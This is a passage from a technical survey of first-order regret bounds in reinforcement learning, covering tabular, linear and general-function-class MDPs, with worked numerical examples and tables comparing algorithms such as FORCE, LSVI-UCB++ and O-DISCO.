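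For ordinary bandits, the danger is that bad luck makes the best action look much worse than it is. Let p be the lowest probability that the learner ever gives to this action, and let ρ = 1/p. A single estimate of its loss can be as large as ρ. With probability 1 − δ, the estimated total exceeds the true total L* by at most about

√(ρ·L*·log(1/δ)) + ρ·log(1/δ).

Since p can fall to 1/T, this could be as large as T. Earlier methods deliberately made the estimates too low to reduce their variance. Lee and colleagues keep the estimates unbiased and use a log barrier with increasing learning rates. Each time an action's probability has more than halved since the last increase, the algorithm multiplies that action's learning rate by e^(1/ln T), which is about 1.075 for a million rounds. Probabilities never fall below 1/T, so over a million rounds each action's rate increases at most about 20 times,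 by a total factor of at most about four.

A higher learning rate helps a rarely chosen action recover quickly once it starts to do well. It also adds a term of about −ρ/(η·log T) to the regret bound. If η is small enough, this term cancels both parts of the estimation error and leaves only a multiple of η·L*, which a first-order bound allows.

The last ingredient is a sharper concentration inequality. Freedman's inequality, the usual tool for sums of this kind, includes a fixed upper limit on the size of a single term, which would be T here. Lee and colleagues prove a version in which the limit can depend on past data, so ρ can replace T, though this adds logarithmic factors.

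For MDPs, they apply the same method to occupancy measures. Since the learner does not know the transition probabilities, it keeps a confidence set of those that fit its data and optimises over all the occupancy measures that they allow. With high probability, regret is at most of order

S·√(H·A·L*) + S⁵·A²,

up to logarithms, even if the adversary reacts to the learner's past actions. The second term is 8 trillion in the example. Since regret can never exceed HT, the bound is informative only after about 800 billion episodes.

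### Correcting the bias from estimated transitions

In June 2026, Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi resolved an open question by giving a policy optimisation algorithm that also achieves a first-order bound with unknown transitions, in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*.

To estimate Qₜ(s, a), the learner divides the observed loss by the probability of visiting s and taking a. When the transitions are unknown, it cannot compute the probability that its policy visits s, so it uses the highest value that its confidence set allows. This makes the estimate too low on average. Suppose the true probability is 0.10 and the confidence set allows anything from 0.08 to 0.125. The average estimate is then 0.10/0.125 = 80 per cent of the true value. The learner can only bound the bias by a fraction w = (0.125 − 0.08)/0.125 = 0.36 of the true value, where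 w is the relative width of the range.

When transitions are unknown, Dann and colleagues cover this bias with a bonus of w·H, since the remaining loss never exceeds H. The width w shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so the bonuses add up to about √T even if the losses are tiny. This is enough for a worst-case bound but not for a first-order one.

Li and colleagues again let the learner predict losses, so it has to estimate only the prediction errors from its visits. Let D be the expected sum of absolute prediction errors from state s and action a to the end of the episode. The bias from dividing by too large a probability is at most w·D. The learner does not know D but can estimate it from the same visits. The new local bonus is w times this estimate, plus w²·H.

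The estimate of D is also too low, by a fraction of at most w. Since D is at most H, the average bonus is still at least

w·(1 − w)·D + w²·H ≥ w·D,

which is enough to cover the bias. The part that does not depend on the predictions now shrinks as w², or about 1/t, so its total grows only logarithmically. For w = 0.01, D = 0.1 and H = 10, the old bonus is 0.1 and the new one averages about 0.002.

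### The transition-variance term

The predictions cause a second error. To turn predicted losses for individual states into a predicted total for the rest of the episode, the learner needs the transition probabilities. How much an error in these probabilities matters depends on how much the possible next states differ in value. Li and colleagues measure this with

W = Σₜ Σ qₜ(s, a)·σₜ²(s, a),

where qₜ is the occupancy measure of the learner's policy, and σₜ²(s, a) is the variance, over the random next state, of the learner's expected loss from there to the end of the episode.

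W can be zero even if L* is large. In an example from the paper, the first action leads to one of two states with unknown probabilities, and both lead to a third state where the loss is always 1. L* is then T, but W = 0, because it makes no difference which of the two states the learner passes through.

Up to logarithms, the leading part of their regret bound is

√(H³·S²·A·min{L*, HT − L*, Q∞, V₁}) + √(S²·A·E[W]).

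The second term would be unnecessary if the transitions were known. Otherwise, some term of this kind is unavoidable, even if the losses never change and the learner sees all of them. Q∞ and V₁ are zero in that case, but the learner still has to find out which actions lead to the good states. Li and colleagues show that for every algorithm there is an MDP with fixed losses in which regret is of order √(H²·S·A·T), or about 316,000 after a million episodes in the example.

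A first-order bound is still possible because W is small when the learner's losses are small. As with fixed cost distributions, the law of total variance limits the part of W from one episode to H times the learner's expected loss. If R is the regret, then

E[W] ≤ H·(L* + R).

Substituting this into the second term gives √(H·S²·A·(L* + R)), and the self-bounding step turns it into √(H·S²·A·L*) plus a lower-order term. The first term is larger by a factor of H, so the first-order rate is √(H³·S²·A·L*). If the learner sees all losses after each episode, the rate improves to √(H·S²·A·L*).

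This paper describes its algorithm as the first for tabular MDPs with unknown transitions to combine data-dependent and best-of-both-worlds guarantees. The claim is safest for policy optimisation, because *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (2023) had already based a best-of-both-worlds result for tabular MDPs on the algorithm of Lee and colleagues.

### The remaining gaps

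The next table compares the leading terms of the first-order bounds under bandit feedback, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column gives the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound for S = 200 and H = 10.

| Transitions | Method | Upper bound | Lower bound | Gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Global optimisation | √(S·A·L*) | √(S·A·L*) | none | 1 |
| Known | Policy optimisation | √(H²·S·A·L*) | √(S·A·L*) | H | 10 |
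| Unknown | Global optimisation | √(H·S²·A·L*) | √(H·S·A·L*) | √S | 14 |
| Unknown | Policy optimisation | √(H³·S²·A·L*) | √(H·S·A·L*) | H·√S | 141 |

The leading term of the 2020 bound by Lee and colleagues is smaller than that of the June 2026 bound by a factor of H. But the newer bound's lower-order terms grow only as S³, and in the example they total about 1.7 billion, compared with 8 trillion for the older bound. The newer bound is therefore smaller until L* reaches about 3 × 10¹⁷, although it applies only to expected regret.

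The extra factor of √S appears because the losses change. If their distribution is fixed, the optimal values of the next states are also fixed, and a proof can directly bound the effect of transition errors on those values. With changing losses, the values differ in every episode, so Li and colleagues bound the error in each transition probability separately. Summing these errors introduces the number of possible next states. The cost bound of Zhang and colleagues for fixed distributions does not have this extra factor of √S. With S counted over all steps, their bound becomes √(H·S·A·L*), which matches the lower bound in the table.

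For worst-case regret, Tiapkin and colleagues (2025) removed the extra √S from policy optimisation when the learner sees all losses, but their bound of √(H⁶·S·A·T) grows faster with H. It is smaller than Li and colleagues' bound of √(H²·S²·A·T) in the same setting only if S is larger than H⁴, which is 10,000 states for episodes of ten steps.

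## Why are large state spaces harder, and how did linear models get a first-order bound?

Bounds for tabular MDPs grow with the number of states, which makes them useless when the states are, for example, camera images. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 100 × 100 pixels, so the learner will almost never see the same state twice. It has to use what happened in some states to predict what will happen in others, and the simplest models that allow this are linear.

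### Linear MDPs and LSVI-UCB

In a linear MDP, the learner knows a feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries for every state and action, and the transition probabilities are linear in these features:

P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩.

The vectors μ(s′) are unknown and may differ between steps. If the features are non-negative and add up to 1, for example, the next-state distribution for each state-action pair is a mixture of d unknown distributions, weighted by the features. A tabular MDP is the special case with d = S·A, where every state-action pair has its own feature.

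The learner can't estimate μ(s′) for every state, so it estimates expected values instead. For any function V, the expected value of V(s′) after taking action a in state s is ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩, where w is the sum of V(s′)·μ(s′) over all next states s′. The learner therefore has to estimate only the d entries of w at each step, which it can do by linear regression.

LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020, works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step it fits w by least squares, using the features from past episodes as inputs and the estimated values of the states that followed as targets. It then sets

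Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩ + β·u(s, a),

and caps the result at H. The last term is the exploration bonus. Its second factor is

u(s, a) = √(φ(s, a)ᵀ·M⁻¹·φ(s, a)),

where the matrix M adds up φφᵀ over all past data for that step, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. In a tabular MDP, u is about 1/√n after n visits. In general, u is small if the learner has seen many similar feature vectors.

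The multiplier β is of order d·H. For each step, the sum of u² over T episodes is at most about d, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the sum of u is at most about √(d·T) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Summing the bonuses over H steps gives regret of order d·H·H·√(d·T) = √(d³·H⁴·T).

### Unequal noise

The factor H in the bonus is the largest value a next state can have, and LSVI-UCB uses it everywhere. For a first-order bound, the bonus has to shrink where values are small.

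As the two-gate example showed, later values can be far above V*, so the noise differs greatly between states. A tabular learner can give each state its own bonus, but a linear learner fits a single vector to the data from all states.

As in contextual bandits, ordinary least squares handles such unequal noise badly. In a simpler problem, a learner estimates one number from 10,000 measurements. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in 9,900 of them and 1 in the other 100. The plain average has a typical error of about 0.001, nearly all of it from the 100 noisy measurements. A guarantee based on the largest standard deviation is weaker, at 1/√10,000 = 0.01. If the learner weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance, the typical error falls to about 0.0001.

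Weighted least squares applies the same idea to regression by dividing each squared error by an estimate of its variance. Zhou and colleagues used it for a related model, linear mixture MDPs. But Wagenmaker and colleagues explain why this is not enough for a first-order bound. Suppose the next state is worth 1 with probability 0.0001 and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is about 0.01. Dividing by it gives the noise variance 1, as intended, but the noise can still be as large as about 100, when the rare value of 1 occurs.

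Bernstein's inequality handles large but rare values well in a tabular MDP, where the range H appears only in a term that shrinks as H/n. In the regression version that Zhou and colleagues proved, the range is part of the multiplier β, so it affects the whole bonus. If σ_min is the smallest standard deviation that the learner uses as a weight, the multiplier is about √d + H/σ_min. The regret bound is then at least of order

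(√d + H/σ_min)·√(σ_min²·H·T) ≥ H·√(H·T).

Raising σ_min reduces the first factor but increases the second, and the product never falls below √(H³·T), however small V* is.

### The Catoni estimator

Wagenmaker and colleagues took their solution from robust statistics. The average of n numbers X₁, …, Xₙ is the value z at which the differences Xᵢ − z add up to zero. Catoni's estimator, from 2012, first compresses the differences. It is the value z that solves

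Σᵢ ψ(α·(Xᵢ − z)) = 0,

where ψ(y) = ln(1 + y + y²) if y ≥ 0, and ψ(y) = −ln(1 − y + y²) if y < 0.

Near zero, ψ(y) is almost equal to y, so ordinary observations count as they do in an average. For large differences ψ grows only logarithmically. The parameter α sets where the compression begins. For independent observations with variance σ² and a suitable α, the error is below

√(2σ²·ln(1/δ) / (n − 2·ln(1/δ)))

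with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The range of the observations does not appear.

Take 100 draws of the scaled variable above, which is 100 with probability 0.0001 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.01 and its variance is about 1. In about one sample in a hundred, one of the draws is 100, and the average is then 1. For δ = 0.01, the recommended α is about 0.29, and the Catoni estimate solves

99·ln(1 + 0.29z + 0.084z²) = ln(1 + 0.29·(100 − z) + 0.084·(100 − z)²).

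The right-hand side is about 6.8, and z is about 0.23. The error is 0.22, within the guaranteed 0.32, while the average is off by 0.99. If the outlier were 10,000 instead and α stayed the same, the average would rise to 100, but the Catoni estimate would rise only to about 0.52.

### From a robust mean to a regression bound

The prediction of weighted least squares for a feature vector φ is itself an average. With n past observations, it is the mean of

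Xᵢ = n·φᵀM⁻¹φᵢ·V(s′ᵢ)/vᵢ²,

where M is now the weighted sum of φᵢφᵢᵀ/vᵢ², plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The algorithm of Wagenmaker and colleagues, called FORCE (First-Order Regret via Catoni Estimation), computes the Catoni estimate of these numbers instead. The error is then at most β·u(s, a), plus a negligible term, and the range affects β only through a logarithm. The weights can therefore be as small as 1/T.

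FORCE sets vᵢ² to an upper bound on the mean square of the next state's value. Values lie between 0 and H, so this mean square is at most H times the mean. The learner already estimates the mean, so FORCE does not need a separate regression for the variance.

The learner estimates V and its expected value from the same data, so the errors are correlated. This problem causes the burn-in term in tabular MDPs, and the proof still has to deal with it here. The standard remedy in linear MDPs, a covering argument, is to choose a finite set of functions such that every V the algorithm could produce is very close to one of them, and to prove the error bound for the whole set at once. The error bound then grows with the logarithm of the set's size.

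In LSVI-UCB, a vector with d entries and a d × d matrix determine V. For d = 10, there are 110 parameters to cover instead of 10. This logarithm is therefore of order d², and because the multiplier β grows with the square root of the logarithm, β is of order d instead of √d.

Catoni estimates complicate the argument because they aren't linear in the features. Each one depends on all the past data, and covering them directly would require about d·T parameters. FORCE therefore replaces them with the linear function that fits them best over all directions of φ. The true expectation is linear and within the error bound of every Catoni estimate, so the best-fitting linear function is also within that bound of the estimates, and at most twice the bound away from the truth.

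Adding up the bonuses then gives regret of about

β·√(d·H·Σv²),

where the sum runs over all steps and episodes. At any one step, the expected value of the rest of the episode is at most V* under the learner's policy, so v² averages at most about H·V*. Over H steps and T episodes the sum is about H²·V*·T. With β of order d, the leading term is √(d³·H³·V*·T). Since this argument limits v² separately at each step and does not use the law of total variance, the bound has an extra factor of √H, as it would in a tabular MDP.

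### What the FORCE bound guarantees

With high probability, the regret of FORCE is at most of order

√(d³·H³·V*·T) + d^3.5·H³,

up to logarithms. This was the first first-order bound for reinforcement learning with large state spaces. In the worst case, V* = H, and its leading term equals the bound for LSVI-UCB.

The leading term is larger than the second term only once T·V* exceeds d⁴·H³. For d = 10, H = 10 and V* = 0.01, that takes a billion episodes. The full theorem also has a factor of log^1.5 in the leading term and log^3.5 in the second, which raise the number to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for a failure probability of about 1 per cent. The bound becomes useful once it drops below the maximum regret of T·V*. Without constants and logarithms, this takes about 550 million episodes, compared with 100 billion for LSVI-UCB.

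FORCE's bound also depends on d more strongly than necessary. The best worst-case rate for linear MDPs is d·√(H³·T), and the leading term of FORCE's bound is smaller than this only if V* is below 1/d. With d = 10, the best policy would have to earn less than 0.1 per episode, out of a possible 10.

Computation is another obstacle, because fitting a linear function to the Catoni estimates in all directions may take time exponential in d. Wagenmaker and colleagues give a faster version that computes only d Catoni estimates, one along each eigenvector of M. It runs in polynomial time if the learner can list all actions, but the regret bound rises to √(d⁴·H³·V*·T) + d⁴·H³.

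Finally, FORCE assumes that rewards are deterministic and known to the learner in advance. In the two-gate example, the learner would know that the goal state is worth 1 but not which actions open the gates. The rewards do not have to be linear in the features, but if they are, a small change to the estimator lets the learner start without knowing them.

### Replacing the Catoni estimator

Later algorithms returned to weighted least squares but limited the effect of outliers differently. An outlier seriously distorts the fit only if it is large and has a strong influence on the fit. After weighting, the noise is at most H/σ, and the influence of an observation with feature uncertainty u is about u/σ. If the learner always keeps σ² at or above γ²·u for some fixed γ, the product H·u/σ² is at most H/γ², even when σ is tiny. Observations with unfamiliar features therefore get less weight, however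 small their estimated variance.

LSVI-UCB++ (He et al., 2023) uses such weights and achieves the best worst-case rate. To remove the extra √d that comes from covering, the analysis splits the estimated value function into the optimal value function and a remainder. Only the remainder needs a cover, because the optimal value function is fixed. The remainder shrinks as the learner improves, and the weights keep its variance small enough to cancel the √d factor from the cover.

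However, LSVI-UCB++ has no first-order guarantee. It weights every observation as if the variance were at least H, as described in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026). Its regret bound therefore grows with √T even in a deterministic MDP.

Two papers from 2023 lowered this floor and allowed random rewards. *Variance-aware robust reinforcement learning with linear function approximation under heavy-tailed rewards* (Li and Sun, 2023) requires the rewards only to have finite variance. It estimates them with a version of Huber regression, which penalises small errors quadratically and large ones almost linearly. The regret bound for its algorithm, VARA, has a leading term of d·√(H·G·T), where G measures the variance of rewards and next-state values. The corresponding first-order rate is d·√(H³·V*·T).

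In *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) improved this rate by √H, to d·√(H²·V*·T), for rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, HEAVY-LSVI-UCB, is computationally efficient and also works when the rewards have infinite variance, as long as their moment of order 1 + ε is finite for some known ε between 0 and 1. Regret then includes a term that grows as T^(1/(1+ε)), or T^(2/3) for ε = 0.5. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case, so when rewards are very noisy, learning them is harder than learning the transitions.

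Both algorithms still need a preliminary estimate of the variances, and the error of this estimate grows as 1/σ_min. A larger floor σ_min reduces the error but adds a term of order σ_min·√T to the regret. The best compromise is to set σ_min proportional to T^(−1/4), which leaves a remainder of order d^3.5·H^2.75·T^(1/4) that does not shrink with V*.

*Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (November 2026) removed this remainder. At each step, the learner runs separate regressions for an optimistic value function, a pessimistic one, and the square of the optimistic one, which it needs to estimate variances. The earlier proof by He and colleagues split only the optimistic value function into an optimal part and the rest. The new proof splits all three targets, which makes the preliminary estimate unnecessary. The variance floor can then be set to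 H²/T, which adds only H³ to the total variance over H·T steps. The researchers developed the proof ideas with Google's Gemini 4 Argon model.

The resulting algorithm, VA-LSVI-UCB++, has regret of order

d·√(H·var) + d⁵·H⁴,

where var adds up the variances of the next state's value along the learner's path, using either the optimal policy's values or those of the policies it played, whichever total is smaller. In a deterministic MDP only the second term remains. The total for the policies played is at most of order H·V*·T, apart from a small additive term, which gives a first-order bound of d·√(H²·V*·T) + d⁵·H⁴. The algorithm is efficient, but it again assumes known, deterministic rewards.

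The next table compares the bounds for d = 10, H = 10 and V* = 0.01, without constants and logarithms. The last column shows when each bound drops below the maximum regret, T·V*.

| Algorithm | Leading term | Other terms | Informative after (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | √(d³H⁴T) | – | 10¹¹ |
| LSVI-UCB++ | d·√(H³T) | d⁷H⁸ | 10¹⁷ |
| FORCE | √(d³H³V*T) | d^3.5·H³ | 5.5 × 10⁸ |
| FORCE, efficient version | √(d⁴H³V*T) | d⁴H³ | 2.6 × 10⁹ |
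| HEAVY-LSVI-UCB | d·√(H²V*T) | d^3.5·H^2.75·T^(1/4) + d⁵H⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹¹ |
| VA-LSVI-UCB++ | d·√(H²V*T) | d⁵H⁴ | 10¹¹ |

The newest bound has the best leading term of the six, but in this example it becomes smaller than the FORCE bound only after about 120 trillion episodes. It is also weaker than the tabular bounds when both apply. For a tabular MDP, d = S·A, so its leading term is √(S·A) times that of the best tabular algorithm, or ten times as large with 20 states and 5 actions.

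### Linear mixture MDPs

Linear mixture MDPs are easier to learn than linear MDPs. The learner knows d base models of the transitions, such as d traffic simulators, and the true transition probabilities are a weighted combination of them with unknown weights θ. For any function V, the learner can compute the expected next value under each base model and use these d numbers as features. The vector to estimate is then θ for every V. In a linear MDP, the vector w changes with V, so the proofs need a cover.

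Zhao and colleagues used this in 2023 to get regret of order

d·√var + d²,

where var is the total variance of the optimal policy's next-state values along the learner's path. Their algorithm is efficient and does not need to know the variances. The bound applies if the transitions are the same at every step and the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1, and apart from logarithms it does not grow with H.

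This is also a first-order bound. The variance of the next state's optimal value is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. If rewards add up to at most 1, summing these variances over an episode and telescoping gives an expected total of at most 2V*, whichever policy the learner plays. Regret is therefore of order d·√(V*·T) + d². For d = 10 and V* = 0.01, this drops below T·V* after about 26,000 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

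No comparable result exists for linear MDPs. Even when transitions are the same at every step, the optimal value function differs between steps, so a learner that pools the data from all H steps must still estimate H different vectors, each with its own noise. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proved a bound for this case that does not grow with H, of order d^5.5·√T + d^6.5, but their algorithm is inefficient and the bound does not improve when the variance is small. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can avoid the dependence on H, or whether any algorithm can do so with a variance-dependent bound.

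## Does predicting the distribution of returns give first-order bounds with general models?

Linear methods rely on features the learner knows in advance. Nobody knows suitable features for camera images, so practitioners train neural networks that learn their own. The theory for this case uses an arbitrary class of N functions. Each function f(s, a) predicts the expected cost from state s to the end of the episode if the learner takes action a and then follows the optimal policy. Suppose an episode's total cost always lies between 0 and 1, and let c* be the optimal policy's expected cost, so that L* = T·c*.

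### Fitted Bellman updates

The learner never observes the optimal future cost, so it builds regression targets from its own predictions. When action a in state s costs c and leads to state s′, the target is

c + min f(s′, a′),

where the minimum runs over the actions a′ in s′, and f is the current prediction for the next step. The average target for a given s and a is the Bellman update of f, or B(f) for short. For example, suppose an action costs 0.1 and leads to state x or y with equal probability, and f predicts a further cost of 0.2 from x and 0.6 from y. The targets are then 0.3 and 0.7, and B(f) is 0.5.

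Regression can recover B(f) only if the class contains it. Realisability guarantees that the class contains the optimal value function, but during learning f is usually some other function. The standard assumption is therefore Bellman completeness, which requires the class to contain B(f) for every f in the class. Linear MDPs satisfy it because the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in the features. For other classes it is a strong condition, and adding a function can break it because the class must then also contain that function's update. *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that realisability is not enough for learning from a fixed dataset, even if the data cover every state that policies can reach.

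The GOLF algorithm (Jin et al., 2021) combines these updates with optimism. It keeps every function that fits its own targets almost as well as the best function in the class fits them. Before each episode, it picks the remaining function with the lowest predicted cost from the starting state, then follows the corresponding policy. With squared loss, its regret is of order H·√(T·dₑ·log N), up to other logarithmic factors, where dₑ is the eluder dimension of the class.

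### Learning a whole distribution

In distributional reinforcement learning, the learner predicts the probability distribution of the remaining cost instead of its mean. The best-known algorithm, C51, divides the range of returns into 51 bins and predicts a probability for each. Such algorithms often outperform those that estimate the mean directly, even though they still pick the action with the best mean. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on small-loss bounds.

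Their algorithm, O-DISCO, has the same structure as GOLF but uses random draws as targets. After a transition to s′, it finds the action with the smallest predicted mean, draws a remaining cost from the predicted distribution for that action, and adds the observed cost c. O-DISCO keeps every candidate whose likelihood on its own draws is close to the highest that any candidate in the class achieves on those draws.

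The proof first shows that candidates with a high likelihood are close to the true distribution. Let g be the true distribution of a draw y, and let f be a wrong one. The average of √(f(y)/g(y)) is Σ √(f(y)·g(y)), which equals 1 − h², where h² is the squared Hellinger distance between f and g. After n independent draws, the average square root of the likelihood ratio is (1 − h²)ⁿ. With h² = 0.01 and 3,000 draws, this is about 10⁻¹³, so f is almost certainly eliminated. For any remaining candidate, the total of h² over the past data is of order log N, up to logarithms of T and H.

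The next step turns this distance into an error in means. Triangular discrimination, which the FastCB analysis uses for single numbers, has a version for distributions:

D = Σ (f(y) − g(y))²/(f(y) + g(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible costs y. It always lies between 2h² and 4h². If f and g have means μ and ν, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|μ − ν| = |Σ y·(f(y) − g(y))| ≤ √(Σ y²·(f(y) + g(y)))·√D ≤ √((μ + ν)·D),

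because y² ≤ y for costs between 0 and 1. With D = 0.01, two distributions whose means add up to 1 can differ in mean by as much as 0.1. If their means add up to 0.01, the difference is at most 0.01.

### From one step to a whole episode

With optimism, the regret in an episode is at most the learner's expected cost minus the predicted cost. This difference equals the sum, over the H steps, of the average error between the prediction and its Bellman update. By the inequality above, these errors are small if the predicted costs along the path are small, but the predictions could be much higher than the true costs.

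To rule this out, Wang and colleagues apply the self-bounding idea across steps. The prediction at each step is at most 1 + 1/H times its update, plus a multiple of H·D. Over H steps, the factors multiply to at most e ≈ 2.72. The predicted costs therefore exceed the true costs by at most a constant factor, apart from the error terms. If v is the expected cost of the learner's policy and D now stands for the total discrimination over the episode, regret in that episode is of order

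√(H·v·D) + H·D.

The remaining candidates fit data from past policies, but regret depends on their errors under the current policy. The eluder dimension links the two, because it limits how often a function that fits all past data can be badly wrong on new data. Over all episodes, D therefore adds up to at most about H·dₑ·log N. After the usual self-bounding step, regret is of order

H·√(L*·dₑ·log N) + H²·dₑ·log N,

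up to logarithms. For H = 10, dₑ = 10, N = 1,000, T = 1,000,000 and c* = 0.01, the two terms are about 8,300 and 6,900, compared with 83,000 for GOLF. The constants in the theorem are 160 and 18,000, however. With these and the logarithms, the second term is about 7 billion for a failure probability of 1 per cent, although regret cannot exceed one million. The eluder dimension can also hide a factor that cancels the gain from a small L*, as Bakhtiari and colleagues point out.

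The theorem gave the first small-loss guarantee for low-rank MDPs, which are linear MDPs with unknown features. The learner has only a class of candidate feature maps. For these MDPs, O-DISCO runs H partial episodes per round and takes a random action at the end of each. The guarantee applies to the average cost of the learned policies and excludes the cost of the random actions.

### Why distributional completeness is stronger

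O-DISCO requires distributional completeness, which means that the class must contain the distributional update of every member. A class that allows every mean between 0 and 1, but only distributions with a single peak, satisfies ordinary completeness but can fail this stronger condition. In the example above, the ordinary update was 0.5, which the class allows as a mean. But if the remaining cost is almost certainly close to 0.2 from x and close to 0.6 from y, the distributional update has two peaks, near 0.3 and 0.7, so it is not in the class. Another random transition one step earlier could produce four peaks.

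The two assumptions coincide if the only cost is 0 or 1 at the end of the episode, because the mean of the remaining cost then determines its whole distribution. In general, a richer class of distributions makes completeness more plausible but increases log N. For low-rank MDPs with M possible values of the total cost, Wang and colleagues construct a class that satisfies distributional completeness, but log N is replaced by d·M plus the logarithm of the number of candidate feature maps. With d = 10, M = 51 and 1,000 feature maps, this is about 517.

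### Variance in place of cost

In February 2024, Wang and colleagues showed that O-DISCO also satisfies a second-order bound, under the same assumptions:

H·√(ΣVar·dₑ·log N) + H^2.5·dₑ·log N,

where ΣVar adds up the variances of the episode cost under the policies that the learner played. The algorithm stays the same, and the improvement comes from a sharper inequality for the difference in means. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof. Since f and g both add up to 1, subtracting a constant from every y leaves Σ y·(f(y) − g(y)) unchanged. If the constant is the midpoint of the two means, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

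(μ − ν)² ≤ (Var(f) + Var(g) + (μ − ν)²/2)·D.

For D ≤ 1, the last term is at most half of the left-hand side, and so

|μ − ν| ≤ √(2·(Var(f) + Var(g))·D).

The new regret bound, like any bound that depends on the variance of the policies played, implies a first-order bound, but it can be much smaller in a deterministic task. If the best policy always has cost 0.5, then with the numbers above, the first-order bound is about 66,000 after a million episodes and grows with √T, while the second-order bound is about 22,000 and grows only logarithmically.

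The weighted regressions used for linear MDPs are hard to extend to other models. They require separate variance estimates, which a likelihood learner does not need because its predicted distributions already contain the variances.

### Log loss without distributions

A first-order bound does not require predicting the distribution of returns. Ayoub and colleagues showed this for batch learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset of n transitions. The standard method, fitted Q-iteration, repeats the Bellman update k times and fits each new function to the targets by least squares. Their version, FQI-LOG, replaces squared loss with log loss and is otherwise the same. It needs only ordinary completeness.

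If the class contained every possible function, changing the loss would make no difference, because both losses would lead the learner to predict the average target for each state and action. With a restricted class, the learner has to trade off errors in some states against errors in others, and log loss gives more weight to targets near 0.

Their analysis uses discounted costs, in which a cost k steps later counts only γᵏ as much. Ordinary Bellman updates reduce errors by a factor of γ. Ayoub and colleagues prove a matching result for Hellinger distance: an update brings √f closer to √f*, where f* is the optimal value function, by a factor of √γ. The distance from f to f* is then at most √C/(1 − √γ) times the distance between f and its own update. C is a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often any policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the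 data. Fitting by log loss controls the distance between f and its update. After k updates, the learned policy's expected cost exceeds c* by at most the order of

(1/(1 − γ)²)·(√(c*·C·log N/n) + C·log N/((1 − γ)²·n) + γᵏ).

For γ = 0.99, C = 10 and N = 1,000, it takes about 7 billion transitions for the middle term to fall below 1, the largest possible cost, even if we ignore constants.

Wang, Kallus and Sun extended the idea to online learning in September 2024 by replacing the squared loss in GOLF with log loss. The resulting regret bound has the same form as O-DISCO's small-loss bound but requires only ordinary completeness. In the low-rank example, d replaces d·M, which reduces this factor from about 517 to about 17. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and assuming similar eluder dimensions, the learner needs about a thirtieth as many episodes for the same accuracy.

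Log loss does not give second-order bounds, though. The earlier counterexample for least squares also applies to log loss if all costs in the common context are near 0.5. Suppose action 1 always costs 0.5 there and action 2 always costs 0.500125. A false function predicts 0.50025 for action 1, which adds only about 0.125 to its total log loss over a million rounds. In the rare context, a single lucky coin flip can add 0.69 to the true function's log loss. The learner then picks the false function and incurs an extra cost of 125 over the next million rounds, although the costs have almost no variance. A likelihood learner that predicts exact outcomes would reject the false function after one observation.

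Wang, Kallus and Sun prove the limitation with a different example. One action always has cost 1/2, and the other's cost is a coin flip with a slightly higher mean. This example separates the methods less clearly, because a likelihood learner can also mistake the coin for a fair one. The online second-order bound allows for this mistake because the coin flip has high variance.

Model-based learners also use likelihood, but they use it to fit the transition probabilities directly. The fit itself requires only realisability, because the observed next states do not depend on the learner's predictions. Wang, Kallus and Sun list model-based learning among the settings to which the theory extends.

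### Absolute error and rewards near the maximum

Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, carried the log-loss bound over to rewards, in the one-step problem where the learner sees every action's reward in a fixed dataset. For rewards between 0 and 1, the learned policy falls short of V* by at most

16·√(2·(1 − V*)·A·log(N/δ)/n) + 136·A·log(N/δ)/n

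with probability 1 − δ. This bound is small when the best policy almost always succeeds, so it corresponds to a small-cost bound, not to the small-reward bounds for linear MDPs. They say that the same proof method covers batch reinforcement learning. Log loss treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, and Wang, Kallus and Sun note that a refined analysis replaces c* with c*·(1 − c*), which is small at both ends.

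Ayoub and colleagues attribute the advantage of log loss to the type of error that matters for decisions. As in Foster and Krishnamurthy's proof, mean absolute errors bound a policy's shortfall, but the analysis of least squares uses root mean squared errors, which can be much larger. Suppose a context appears once in 10,000 rounds and the prediction there is off by 0.5, while all others are exact. The mean absolute error is 0.00005, but the root mean squared error is 0.005.

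Minimising absolute error directly would not work because the learner would predict median costs. An action that costs 1 in 40 per cent of rounds and 0 otherwise has a median cost of 0, so it would look better than an action that always costs 0.1. Log loss avoids this problem because predicting the mean minimises its expected value.

### The experiments

The cleanest comparisons of squared loss and log loss come from control tasks in which a good policy incurs no cost. Ayoub and colleagues used a version of mountain car, where an underpowered car has 800 steps to reach a hilltop and incurs a cost of 1 if it fails. They collected up to 30,000 random trajectories per dataset, of which only 1, 5 or 30 reached the top. FQI-LOG learned a near-optimal policy from data with a single success. Across 90 datasets, it achieved much lower costs than the squared-loss version while using fewer trajectories.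 It also needed less data to balance an inverted pendulum for 3,000 steps.

Both methods had the same data, features and optimiser, but the comparison may favour log loss. The predictions passed through a sigmoid, which keeps them between 0 and 1. This makes squared loss non-convex, so the optimiser may not have found its minimum.

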